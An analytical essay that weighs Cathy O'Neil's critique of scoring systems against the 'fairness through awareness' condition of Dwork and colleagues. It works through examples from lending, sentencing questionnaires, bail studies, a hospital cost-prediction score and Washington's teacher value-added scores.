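# Big-data scoring systems and inequality: O'Neil's critique and the "fairness through awareness" condition

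## Scoring systems and the two texts about them

A scoring system turns data about a person into a number or category, which an institution uses to decide how to treat that person. Lenders use scores to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to screen job applications, school districts use them to rate teachers, and judges in many American states consult them before sentencing. Scoring systems appeal to institutions because a computer can sort thousands of applications in seconds and applies the same rule to all of them. But if the rule is bad, it can misjudge a great many people at once.

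Two texts have shaped much of the debate about this worry. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil argued that many scoring systems are secret, widely used and harmful, especially to the poor. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed a mathematical condition for fair treatment, which requires an institution to treat similar people similarly.

### From an applicant's data to a decision

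An invented applicant, Maria, asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank wants to know whether she will repay. It cannot look that up, so it chooses an outcome it can look up for past borrowers, such as default within two years, and tries to predict that outcome for her. The outcome a score is built to predict is its target.

Maria has made one late payment in the past two years and owes 40% of her total credit card limit. Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 earlier borrowers with similar histories, and 80 of them defaulted. Her estimated risk of default is then 8%. A real model fits a formula to many such details at once and usually converts the result into points, but the reasoning is the same.

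The bank needs a cut-off to turn Maria's 8% default risk into a decision. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on one that ends in default. At a default risk of p, its expected gain in dollars is 1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p, or 1,000 − 10,000p. That is zero when p is 10%, so the bank lends below 10% and refuses above it. Maria's loan has an expected gain of $200, so she gets it. If the bank's own costs rose so that a repaid loan earned only $600, the break-even point would drop to 6.25% and the bank would refuse her, although nothing about her had changed. The cut-off reflects the bank's finances and priorities, and people tend to overlook it because the score looks like the scientific part.

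Cut-offs can also have serious consequences outside lending. O'Neil opens her book with Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C., who had excellent reviews from her principal and her pupils' parents. At the end of the 2010–11 school year, the district fired her and 205 other teachers because their evaluation scores fell below a minimum. Half of Wysocki's evaluation came from a statistical estimate of how much she had improved her pupils' test results.

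Now suppose the bank has no payment record for Maria and knows only her postcode. Of 1,000 earlier borrowers from that postcode, 130 defaulted. The bank now estimates her risk at 13%, expects a loss of $300 instead of a gain, and turns her down. The postcode is a proxy, meaning data used in place of what one wants to know. O'Neil describes the difference as one between asking "How have you behaved in the past?" and asking "How have people like you behaved in the past?"

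This contrast is slightly overstated, because even when the bank had Maria's payment record, it judged her by what 1,000 other people had done. The two cases differ in how closely the data is tied to her own conduct. She made those payments and can make the next ones on time, but she can get a better postcode only by moving house.

Proxies are also much older than computers. O'Neil describes the local banker before credit scores, who knew an applicant's race, churchgoing habits and family troubles and let them affect his judgment of whether the applicant would repay. In the 1950s, on her account, the mathematician Earl Isaac and the engineer Bill Fair devised a model that used only a borrower's finances, mostly debts and bill-paying. This was the origin of the FICO score, which American credit agencies still use. She says it predicted risk far more accurately than the bankers had and opened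 credit to millions of new customers. In lending, she therefore objects mainly to e-scores rather than to scoring itself. E-scores are her term for unregulated stand-ins for credit scores, which companies build from browsing, location and purchases.

A decision rule maps people to outcomes. The bank's rule gives a loan to everyone whose risk is below 10% and refuses everyone else. Dwork and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the rule gives each person a probability of each outcome and the outcome is then drawn at random. A hard cut-off is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Under the bank's cut-off, an applicant with a 9.9% risk is certain to get a loan and one with a 10.1% risk is certain to be refused, though the two are practically alike. A rule that uses chance could give the first a 52% chance of a loan and the second 48%. Probabilities make it possible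 to measure how differently a rule treats two people, and the paper's requirement, known as the Lipschitz condition, is that this difference be no larger than the difference between the two people.

A protected group is a group, such as a racial minority, whose members society wants to shield from discrimination. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, bars lenders from linking race or sex to a person's score. A bank can obey by deleting the race column from its data, which Dwork and colleagues call "fairness through blindness", but Maria's postcode may still reveal a good deal about her race. In their mathematics, the protected group can be any set of people, labelled S. O'Neil writes about racial minorities but even more about the poor, a group that discrimination law mostly omits. A regulator could put the poor into S without changing the theory.

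### The book and the paper

O'Neil has worked in the field she criticises. She wrote her doctoral thesis in mathematics at Harvard on algebraic number theory, then taught at Barnard College in New York before becoming a quantitative analyst at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. She had been there a little over a year when the financial system crashed in autumn 2008. O'Neil writes that the crash showed her how much mathematics was fuelling the world's problems. She then worked as a data scientist at start-ups, where she built models to predict people's purchases and clicks, and later became an auditor of algorithms.

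O'Neil calls a scoring system a weapon of math destruction, or WMD, if it is opaque, works at large scale and damages the people it scores. She makes her case through examples, with chapters on college admissions, advertising, criminal justice, hiring, working conditions, credit, insurance and politics, and the book contains almost no mathematics. She does not want institutions to stop predicting things about people. In 2013 she worked as an unpaid intern for New York City on a model of how long homeless families would stay in shelters. She compares it to the models that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, but the city meant to use its predictions to match families with services. A high-risk prediction could bring a family help, while it might bring a defendant a longer sentence. Much of her argument depends on this difference in what institutions do with a score, more than on how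 well the score predicts.

Five computer scientists wrote "Fairness Through Awareness". Cynthia Dwork and Omer Reingold worked at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley, Moritz Hardt at IBM's Almaden research centre, and Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel at the University of Toronto. Dwork was already known for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results of analysing a database will reveal very little about any one person in it. Dwork and colleagues present their fairness condition as a generalisation of differential privacy. They say a long conversation with Amos Fiat, another computer scientist, started the project.

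"Fairness Through Awareness" consists of definitions, theorems and proofs, with no experiments and no data on real borrowers. The "awareness" in the title refers to a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, and the institution has to know and respect this measure. This requires the institution to know more about people than it would under blindness, in particular when the same fact means different things in different groups.

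The paper came out before the book, which is far better known, so it is a response to the problem and not to O'Neil. Its five authors first posted it in April 2011, revised it that November and published it in the proceedings of a theoretical computer science conference in 2012. The book came out in September 2016; a review from the middle of that month, The Scholarly Kitchen's *"Weapons of Math Destruction," by Cathy O'Neil* (2016), called it "just out". If either text influenced the other, the paper influenced the book. A footnote in O'Neil's conclusion cites Dwork for the point that analysts who include race in their data can measure racial injustice where they find it, but the source it gives is a 2015 newspaper interview with Dwork.

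### Capital One's first-time visitors

The two texts do share a journalistic source, *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, a front-page Wall Street Journal article by Emily Steel and Julia Angwin published on 4 August 2010. It describes a tracking firm called [x+1]. From a single click on a website, the firm correctly identified Carrie Isaac as a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. It deduced that a Nashville architect was childless, liked to travel and bought used cars, and that a Colorado building contractor was a skier with a degree who looked like a good credit risk. Capital One, a large American card issuer, used the firm's calculations to decide instantly which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website.

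According to Fox News, which carried a condensed version of the report, the firm did not have visitors' names. It matched their online behaviour, which tracking technologies had gathered mostly without their knowledge, against records of details such as home ownership, family income, marital status and favourite restaurants, and then drew statistical conclusions. "We never don't know anything about someone," its chief executive, John Nardone, told the reporters. This was a boast; the firm got some details wrong, and three good guesses do not establish its error rate.

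Capital One replied that it did not use all of the firm's targeting technology and did not prevent anyone from applying for any card. Its spokeswoman, Pam Girardo, said the company suggested products it thought would interest visitors and left them free to explore the others.

The steps are the same as in Maria's case. The data are browsing records and any other data matched to them. The score is one of 66 categories. Dwork and colleagues mention one called "White Picket Fences", for people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000, which would roughly fit Isaac. The decision is which card to display, and on what terms. The important difference is that Maria applied for something and received an answer, while the visitor to the website has not yet asked for anything. A visitor who sees an expensive card has no particular reason to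 suspect that the next visitor saw a cheap one.

Capital One's reply therefore only partly answers the concern. It is a good answer to the charge of turning people away, but Dwork and colleagues were worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards less advantageous credit. Steering works through what people see first, and a visitor who is free to look at every card may still take the one on the screen. Dwork and colleagues did not, however, claim to have found steering; they only raised it as a concern. Establishing it would have required comparing the offers shown to visitors of different races who were otherwise alike, and the practice as reported does not show what that comparison would find.

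The paper's last section discusses another Wall Street Journal report, from November 2010, on life insurers that were experimenting with online data to assess applicants' health risks. Here too, the companies stressed that the databases would not make final decisions. The databases would speed up applications from people who looked like good risks, and everyone else would go through the usual assessment, which involved blood and urine tests. A faster route for some people is still a difference in treatment, though it may well be a mild one. A definition of fairness that covered only outright refusals would leave out both this difference and the choice of which card to show.

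O'Neil also describes the credit card practice. She writes that companies "such as Capital One" carry out rapid calculations as soon as someone arrives on their website, and her notes cite the same article by Steel and Angwin as the computer scientists do. In her examples, a shopper who clicks on new Jaguars is probably richer than one looking up a 2003 Taurus, and companies consider a visitor whose computer is in a wealthy part of San Francisco a better prospect than one across the bay in East Oakland. Her main concern is that the person in East Oakland, who was already struggling, is then offered less credit at higher interest.

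Dwork and colleagues treat the same facts as a design problem. In their version, [x+1] would hold the data and assign visitors to categories, and Capital One would state its loss from each possible assignment. [x+1] would then choose the assignment that minimises Capital One's expected loss, subject to the rule that similar visitors must have similar chances of landing in each category. Dwork and colleagues distrust the company that wants to do the sorting and deliberately withhold the data from it. But they assume that the party holding the data is trustworthy, and in their example that party is a tracking firm. O'Neil would be unlikely to accept this assumption.

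O'Neil describes many harms but doesn't formally define fairness. "Fairness Through Awareness", a paper by five computer scientists, gives a formal definition, along with a short, informal list of abuses that it should rule out. Which of the harms O'Neil describes would the paper's condition prevent?

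## O'Neil's three tests for a harmful scoring system

At the end of her first chapter, O'Neil proposes three questions for recognising a WMD. Is the model opaque, or even invisible, to the people it scores? Does it work against their interests? Can it grow to cover a very large number of people? She shortens these to opacity, damage and scale.

The question about damage is hard to answer because O'Neil combines it with the question of whether the model is unfair. A prison sentence works against the interests of everyone who receives one, including those who deserve it. To call the damage unfair, she needs a view of what a court or lender may properly consider, and she gives hers case by case. Her main case is a questionnaire for prisoners.

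### The LSI–R questionnaire

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI–R) is a questionnaire for prisoners that dates from 1995. Statisticians used thousands of inmates' answers to find which answers go with reoffending, and gave those more points. A prisoner's total puts him in a low, medium or high risk category. Some questions cover his crimes, such as how many earlier convictions he has and what part drugs and alcohol played. Others cover his first involvement with the police and whether his friends and relatives have criminal records. The questionnaire leaves out race, which it would be illegal to ask about, but O'Neil thinks the other answers make that question almost superfluous.

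O'Neil's evidence on police contact comes from the New York Civil Liberties Union. Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7% of the city's population but 40.6% of the people police stopped and frisked, roughly 14 times the rate for other New Yorkers. More than 90% of those stopped were innocent. A young man from a heavily policed area can therefore have an early police contact to report even if he has behaved no worse than a young man in the suburbs.

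In an invented example, a risk score gives 3 points for an earlier conviction, 2 for early police contact and 2 for a relative with a record, and a total of 6 or more means high risk. Two men have committed the same offence, and each has one earlier conviction. The man from the suburbs scores 3. Police stopped the other man at 15, and his brother has been in prison, so he scores 7. Even if the points are statistically sound because men who score 7 reoffend more often, O'Neil would still object. She holds that courts should judge people by what they do and not by who they are, so any weight above zero on family or neighbourhood is unreasonable.

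By O'Neil's account, the LSI–R is clearly opaque. Prison officials do not disclose its purpose, because prisoners who knew it might change their answers to get a better score. Most prisoners never learn their scores, and those who do cannot see how their answers produced them. The worry about gaming is reasonable but applies to only part of the questionnaire. A prisoner can easily lie about his friends, but he cannot hide a conviction that is on file. Secrecy is therefore most useful for preventing false answers to the questions that O'Neil thinks should not be asked at all.

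The damage depends on what officials do with the score. O'Neil reports that officials in Rhode Island used the scores only to choose prisoners for programmes to reduce reoffending. In Idaho and Colorado, judges used them to guide sentencing, so a high score could mean more years in prison and perhaps, through a feedback loop, a greater chance of returning. All three states use the same questionnaire. Her tests therefore judge how a score is used, and the same score can pass in one state but fail in another.

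This also affects her evidence on scale. Her count of at least 24 states using the LSI–R in 2016 includes Rhode Island, so it overstates how widely the questionnaire was used in the way she objects to.

### Baseball and the FICO score

O'Neil contrasts the LSI–R with the models baseball teams use to predict how players will perform. Anyone can look up the statistics that go into them. The data are balls, strikes and hits, which are close to what the teams want to predict, so analysts rarely need proxies. During the season, analysts can check their predictions against new results from an average of 12 or 13 games a day and see where they went wrong. The players also want to win, which is the model's objective, although she admits that some will quibble with their numbers when they negotiate a contract.

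Her other example of a good model is the FICO credit score, at least when lenders use it to make loan decisions. She points out that credit agencies can see which borrowers default and adjust the formula if people with high scores default more often than expected. FICO tells people on its website that they can improve their scores by reducing debt, paying bills on time and stopping ordering new cards. Borrowers have a legal right to see the report behind the score and to ask for corrections, though this can be very slow. Unlike e-scores, the FICO score draws on the borrower's own record.

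FICO meets O'Neil's tests for scale and damage, since it reaches far more people than the LSI–R and a low score can deprive someone of a home. It stays off her list mostly because people can see and correct it. But her three questions state her standard incompletely, because they omit two features she praises, relevant data and learning from mistakes. Amazon's recommendations show why learning from mistakes matters separately from openness. If Amazon began recommending lawn care books to teenage girls, she writes, clicks would plummet and its programmers would fix the fault, although no customer can inspect the formula.

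Even FICO gets incomplete feedback, because lenders can see which borrowers default but not whether an applicant they all refused would have repaid.

### Why the poor are scored more often

In her subtitle, O'Neil claims that big data increases inequality. Her general argument is that scoring one more person costs almost nothing, so scores appeal most to institutions that handle many people on tight budgets. A fast-food chain or a cash-strapped urban school district will rely on them more than an expensive law firm or an exclusive private school, which can afford interviews and recommendations. As she puts it, the privileged "are processed more by people, the masses by machines." This argument doesn't depend on anyone intending to harm the poor, or even on the scores being biased.

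Personal treatment helps most when something has gone wrong. An interviewer can listen to an applicant explain a bad year, while someone rejected by a fast-food chain may have nobody to explain it to. Sarah Wysocki, the fired Washington teacher, had a principal who could vouch for her, and within days she had a job in an affluent district that did not fire teachers over their pupils' test results.

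Suppose every score wrongly rejects 5% of the suitable people it is applied to, and the mistakes are independent. Someone who faces ten scored decisions in a year has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful rejection, compared with about 10% for someone who faces two. The difference comes entirely from how often institutions score each person.

But people judged the wealthier person in the other eight decisions, and people also make mistakes. If human interviewers wrongly rejected 20% of suitable applicants, a suitable applicant would have an 89% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in ten interviews, compared with 40% for ten scores. O'Neil gives a good reason to think that the poor are scored more often, but whether this leaves them worse off depends on how they would fare under the alternative. In her own history of lending, the personal attention that the local banker of the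 1950s gave everyone worked well for people in his circle and badly for everyone else.

### Degrees, doubtful cases and chosen examples

O'Neil allows for some "quibbles" about the three tests. Some prisoners can see their scores, so the LSI–R is not totally opaque. She also counts some systems that are still small as WMDs because they might grow. That makes the scale test quite weak, since almost any computer program might grow. The one model she excludes on this ground is her own method of planning family meals, which other people are unlikely ever to use.

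She also concedes that WMDs help many people, by sending some to Harvard, finding others cheap loans and shortening some prisoners' sentences. She answers that what matters is how many suffer. Her examples cannot support this claim about numbers by themselves, because she chose them for the harm they show. She says openly that big data has enough evangelists and that she will concentrate on the damage. This is a fair way to show that a kind of harm exists, but it doesn't show how common the harm is or how many people would have suffered without the score.

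In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2016), O'Neil said that the people who own a scoring system decide what counts as success, which is often profit, and that their success need not be good for the person scored. This seems a sounder basis for the damage test than a count of winners and losers, because an outsider can check what the owner is trying to achieve and whether the people scored would want it too.

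### The human alternative

The most serious objection to the book concerns what O'Neil compares the scores with. In his review, *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, Collins (2017) asked what the right benchmark was: "Perfection? Or the system it is replacing?" He praised her account of badly made scores, such as the one for teachers, but thought that many of her stories feature a person an algorithm misjudged and leave out the people a banker or an interviewer would have misjudged.

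One of Collins's examples is ZestFinance, a payday lender that charged about 60% less than its industry's norm. It looked for any detail that predicted repayment, including whether applicants used capital letters correctly. O'Neil objects that poorly educated people pay more because of this. Collins replies that she overlooks the borrowers who got the cheapest loans, and that even those who paid extra probably paid less than they would have elsewhere.

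Collins also says that O'Neil misunderstands the courts. She argues that a judge would not let a prosecutor bring up the criminal record of a defendant's brother, so a questionnaire should not either. According to Collins, such facts are inadmissible when a court decides guilt but central to sentencing, when courts hear character references and accounts of a tough upbringing. He is right that sentencing is different, but a defence lawyer usually describes a tough upbringing to win a shorter sentence, while the LSI–R counts similar facts towards a higher risk score. O'Neil's complaint therefore still applies, but more narrowly.

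The best-known evidence for Collins's side is a study of bail in New York City that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, then simulated what would have happened if the city had followed the model's ranking. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in crime. The study measured crime mainly as failure to appear.

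The study also suggests how the judges erred. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) adds that judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record. A second model, which the researchers trained only to imitate the judges, did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it left out their inconsistencies between cases.

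Black and Hispanic defendants accounted for nearly 90% of jail spells, so they stood to benefit most from the reduction in jailing. If O'Neil's readers persuaded courts to stop using every predictive score, some of the people she wants to protect could be jailed needlessly.

The figures come from a simulation. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. They also assumed that the model's recommendations would replace the judges' decisions, whereas courts normally give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. And a better ranking of bail defendants doesn't settle whether a judge in Idaho should count a prisoner's relatives against him.

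### O'Neil's reply and the newer evidence

O'Neil had already conceded part of this objection in her book. She wrote that risk scores were an improvement on judges "by many measures", because they made sentences more consistent and somewhat shorter on average, but she objected that they might hide human prejudice instead of removing it. Collins himself notes that in a radio-style interview before he read the book, she had argued for improving flawed algorithms rather than always going back to the old way.

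She gave a fuller answer in July 2026 on the SuperDataScience podcast, in the episode *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)*. A listener at Deutsche Bank asked whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. O'Neil said she favoured testing both. She said an institution should run an algorithm alongside its staff before replacing them, which would force it to decide what doing the job well means. Washington, she said, had never compared its teacher scores with its earlier evaluations, partly because people could not agree on the best evaluation method.

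This largely accepts Collins's benchmark. It also puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants to introduce the score, which seems right, since the institution has data that the people it scores lack.

Researchers have made many such comparisons in criminal justice. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies covering 45,673 judgments of risk. Risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgment did, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. This is much stronger evidence on accuracy than a collection of cases.

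A tool can beat human judgment and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. According to a research summary from Palo Alto University, on average, 41% of people whom tools classified as high risk for violence went on to commit a violent offence, while the low-risk label was right 91% of the time. That accuracy may be good enough for deciding whom to release or help, but it is a poor basis for adding years to a sentence. O'Neil's distinction between helpful and punitive uses matters most here.

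*Man and machine* also describes research on the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use before trial. The score's recommendations produced more errors than judges working alone, and more false alarms about reoffending, which suggests that it recommended cash bail too often. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment with the same score. In preliminary data, giving judges the score changed their decisions little overall. It appeared to widen an existing gap between the treatment of men and women and had no substantial effect on racial differences. The success of Kleinberg's model in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well a court's own score will work.

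New York City now gives judges a score that predicts whether defendants will return to court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or supervision for 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of white defendants. But among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool had recommended for such release, judges granted it to 43% of white, 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants.

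The gap of 17 percentage points between Black and white defendants shrank to 9 when the researchers controlled for factors including criminal history and housing. They could not tell whether the judges had looked at the recommendations. Under state law, judges must also consider some things that the tool leaves out, so not every departure from its recommendations is a mistake. Still, in this case the recommendations differed less by race than the decisions of the judges, who were free to overrule them.

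The New York tool also poses a problem for O'Neil's rule against counting a person's circumstances. Both the tool and the judges take housing into account, but Goh and colleagues concluded that the judges gave it too much weight. Judges were much less likely to follow a recommendation for release when the defendant had no current address. A strict ban on such data would rule out the tool because it counts homelessness, but would leave the decisions to judges, who count it more heavily.

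Sometimes the alternative to a score is a simple fixed rule, which can do damage on a large scale without any data science. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a court system that once used a rigid schedule to set bail for minor offences. The schedule tied release to the ability to pay, so many low-income defendants stayed in jail.

### The tests as O'Neil restated them in 2026

The Los Angeles Times (2016) gave O'Neil's criteria as scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm. In her SuperDataScience interview ten years later, she said algorithms are terrifying because of their secrecy, a lack of accountability and people having no choice about using them. She uses "lack of accountability" to mean that nobody in particular has the job of checking whether the system is right or answering for its mistakes. She thinks the algorithm's complexity is irrelevant and that it could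 be a flow chart. She still ranks reoffending scores among the worst and says some are just questionnaires whose points someone adds up.

Secrecy is the only item on both lists. Harm is no longer a separate test, though O'Neil clearly still has harmful systems in mind. Accountability and choice concern the institution around a score more than the score itself. The summary of another interview, *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), likewise says that context, not just code, determines whether a system causes harm. This fits the LSI–R, whose points Rhode Island and Idaho use for different purposes.

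The new list explains her approval of FICO better than the old one did. Mortgage applicants can hardly opt out of credit scoring, but the law lets them see and dispute their credit reports. A prisoner filling in a compulsory questionnaire has neither protection. The new list also applies to human decision-makers, who mostly did not meet the test of scale. The 1950s banker kept his reasons to himself, rarely had to defend them and, in a small town, might be the only lender available. O'Neil now says that she really audits bureaucracies, and a bureaucracy can be secretive and unaccountable with or without a computer.

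Replacing the test of scale with a test of choice also covers smaller systems. One state's prison service scores far fewer people than FICO does, but its prisoners can't take their cases to another state.

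## Stand-in data, wrong targets and small samples

Baseball teams can predict a player's hits from his earlier hits. Few institutions have data so close to what they want to know, so some have to use data about something else. Others predict an outcome that is easy to measure instead of the one they care about, or judge a person on so few results that luck can decide the score. Gathering more results reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a badly chosen target.

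### How a website visit becomes a credit offer

O'Neil explains that American companies build e-scores partly because a rule meant to protect borrowers bars them from using credit scores for marketing. They build these substitutes from data that the law hardly regulates, which can include a person's location, browsing, occupation, spending habits and the value of their house.

Suppose Maria, the borrower with one late payment, looks at a card company's website before she applies for anything. The company cannot see her payment record, but 10% of its past customers defaulted, so it starts with odds of 1 to 9 that she will. Her computer's location puts her in a poor neighbourhood, and defaulters were twice as likely as other customers to live in one. That doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a risk of 18%. She has also been reading advertisements for old used cars, which defaulters were one and a half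 times as likely to do. That raises the odds to 3 to 9, a risk of 25%, whereas her payment record would have put her risk at 8%. The company shows her a card with a low limit and a high interest rate.

The last step in that calculation is suspect because people in poor neighbourhoods are more likely to shop for old cars. Maria's browsing partly repeats the information in her location, so the company has counted her poverty twice. A competent modeller would estimate the effect of both details together and might arrive at 20%.

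O'Neil's objection applies even when the modelling is careful. If an e-score correctly puts visitors' risk of not paying their bills at 25%, 75 of every 100 such visitors would have paid, but all 100 see the expensive card. O'Neil concedes that proxies often work and that these models put most people in the right group. She worries about the person put in the wrong group, who rarely finds out and has no file to correct. Her other example is a Virginia company whose technology ranks people who phone call centres. Those who look profitable quickly reach a human operator, while the rest wait longer or go to an outsourced centre where machines handle most of the calls.

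When people ask O'Neil how to teach ethics to data scientists, she suggests asking the class whether an e-score should include race. Students say that this would be unfair and probably illegal. She then asks about postcodes, which seem harmless until the students notice that using them builds past injustices into the model. In her view, a modeller who includes the postcode is expressing the opinion that a neighbourhood's history should help decide what loan a resident gets. As with the prisoners' questionnaire, this objection applies even if the model is accurate.

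A card company could reply that ignoring location also harms some people. It would then have to treat every visitor as an average risk, and reliable people in safer areas would pay for defaults elsewhere. Checking each visitor's own payment record would avoid this, but the marketing rule forbids it. O'Neil sees some sense in the rule, since a credit history is highly personal, but she doesn't say whether privacy should take priority over using more relevant data. She also gives no error rates for e-scores, so it is hard to tell how many people get a worse offer than their own record would justify.

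Whether data is a proxy also depends on what it is used to judge. A record of paid bills is close to direct evidence of whether someone will repay a loan, but an employer uses it as a stand-in for honesty or diligence. O'Neil cites a survey by the Society for Human Resource Management in which nearly half of American employers screened potential hires by their credit reports. Many hard-working people miss payments because they fall ill or their employer closes, and an employer can't tell them from careless people by reading a credit report.

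### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to find the patients who most need one. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The score left out race, and its target was the patient's medical spending in the following year.

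The score predicted spending well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and laboratory results than White patients with the same score.

The explanation is that the model predicts patients' costs. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, even though everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, working hours and child care, and that distrust and discrimination also keep Black patients from getting treatment. If one of two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200, a programme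 that takes everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000 will leave out the second patient even if its predictions are perfect. A more accurate model would therefore make this mistake more consistently.

In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. To do this, they used data on how ill everyone had turned out to be, which a hospital doesn't have when it selects patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

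The researchers also tried changing the target. They trained three new models on the hospital's own data, leaving out race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
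| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. This increase is a better guide than the 46.5% figure to what a hospital could achieve in practice. However, the selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme exists mainly to save money.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. A new target that combined health with cost then reduced the excess illness among Black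 patients at the same score by 84%, again without using race.

Illness is a better target than cost but still imperfect. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the barriers that lower Black patients' costs may also hide some of their illnesses. Adding data to the model might not help either. For example, patients who live far from the hospital might cost less than equally ill patients nearby because they come less often. Including distance would then improve the prediction of cost but push the distant patients further down the list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health care case to examine such choices about which risk factors to include.

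Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that an audit begun after an institution has chosen its target may approve an unequal policy. But a hospital can test a target with little data. The method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* identified the least biased of these outcomes from 1,024 records, 3% of the available data.

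The case also complicates O'Neil's distinction between helpful and punitive scores, because this score was used only to offer help, yet it harmed people by leaving them out.

### Washington's teacher scores

Washington's school district had good reason to want to evaluate its teachers, since O'Neil reports that only 8% of the city's eighth graders were at grade level in mathematics in 2007. The district's new chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009. Because administrators might favor bad teachers who were their friends, IMPACT gave pupils' test results heavy weight in some teachers' evaluations. The district hired a consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research, to work out how much each teacher had contributed to those results.

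Mathematica used a value-added model, which compares each pupil's result with a prediction. Suppose a girl scored 60 last year. Pupils with the same earlier score and a similar background average 64 this year, but she gets 61, 3 points below her predicted score. The teacher's value-added is the average of these differences across the class. *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2013-2014 School Year* (Isenberg and Walsh, 2014) lists the inputs to a later version of the model as test scores, pupils' backgrounds and "dosage" (how much of the year a pupil spent at each school and with each teacher).

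The model has no data on whether the girl's family moved house in March or another child was bullying her, so her 3 points reflect both the teacher's work and everything else that happened to her. Across a class, some of these other influences cancel out, because other pupils had a good year for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

The more pupils a teacher has, the more these accidents cancel out. Suppose accidents typically move one pupil's result by 15 points up or down. In a class of 25, they move the average by about 3 points, which is 15 divided by the square root of 25. If the district marks down every teacher whose class average is 5 or more points below expectation, an average teacher has about a 5% chance of being marked down in any year. With 100 pupils, accidents move the average by only 1.5 points, and the risk falls to about 1 in 2,300.

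O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher on 25 or 30 pupils, and says that a search engine's standards would require thousands or even millions. She is right that the sample is too small but exaggerates how much larger it needs to be. With classes this size, combining four years of results would halve the error. But a district in a hurry to dismiss bad teachers won't wait four years, and Wysocki had been at her school for only two.

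Statisticians can also adjust for noise, as *Shrinkage of Value-Added Estimates* (2016) explains. The usual adjustment, shrinkage, pulls every estimate towards the average, the least precise ones most. If real differences between teachers are typically 3 points and chance also moves a class by 3 points, shrinkage halves the estimate, so a teacher at −6 moves to −3. With 100 pupils, she would move only to −4.8. This protects teachers with very small classes from extreme scores. But if a bad teacher and an unlucky one both have ordinary classes and start at −6, both end at −3.

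Wysocki suspected a different fault, that her pupils' earlier test scores had been inflated. Many of them came from Barnard Elementary School, where 29% of pupils had reached an advanced reading level, five times the district average. But when term began, many of them struggled to read simple sentences. Newspaper investigations later found an unusual number of corrected answers on the tests at 41 of the district's schools, including Barnard. Teachers there had a motive to cheat, since their jobs depended on the results and good scores could earn them bonuses of up to $8,000.

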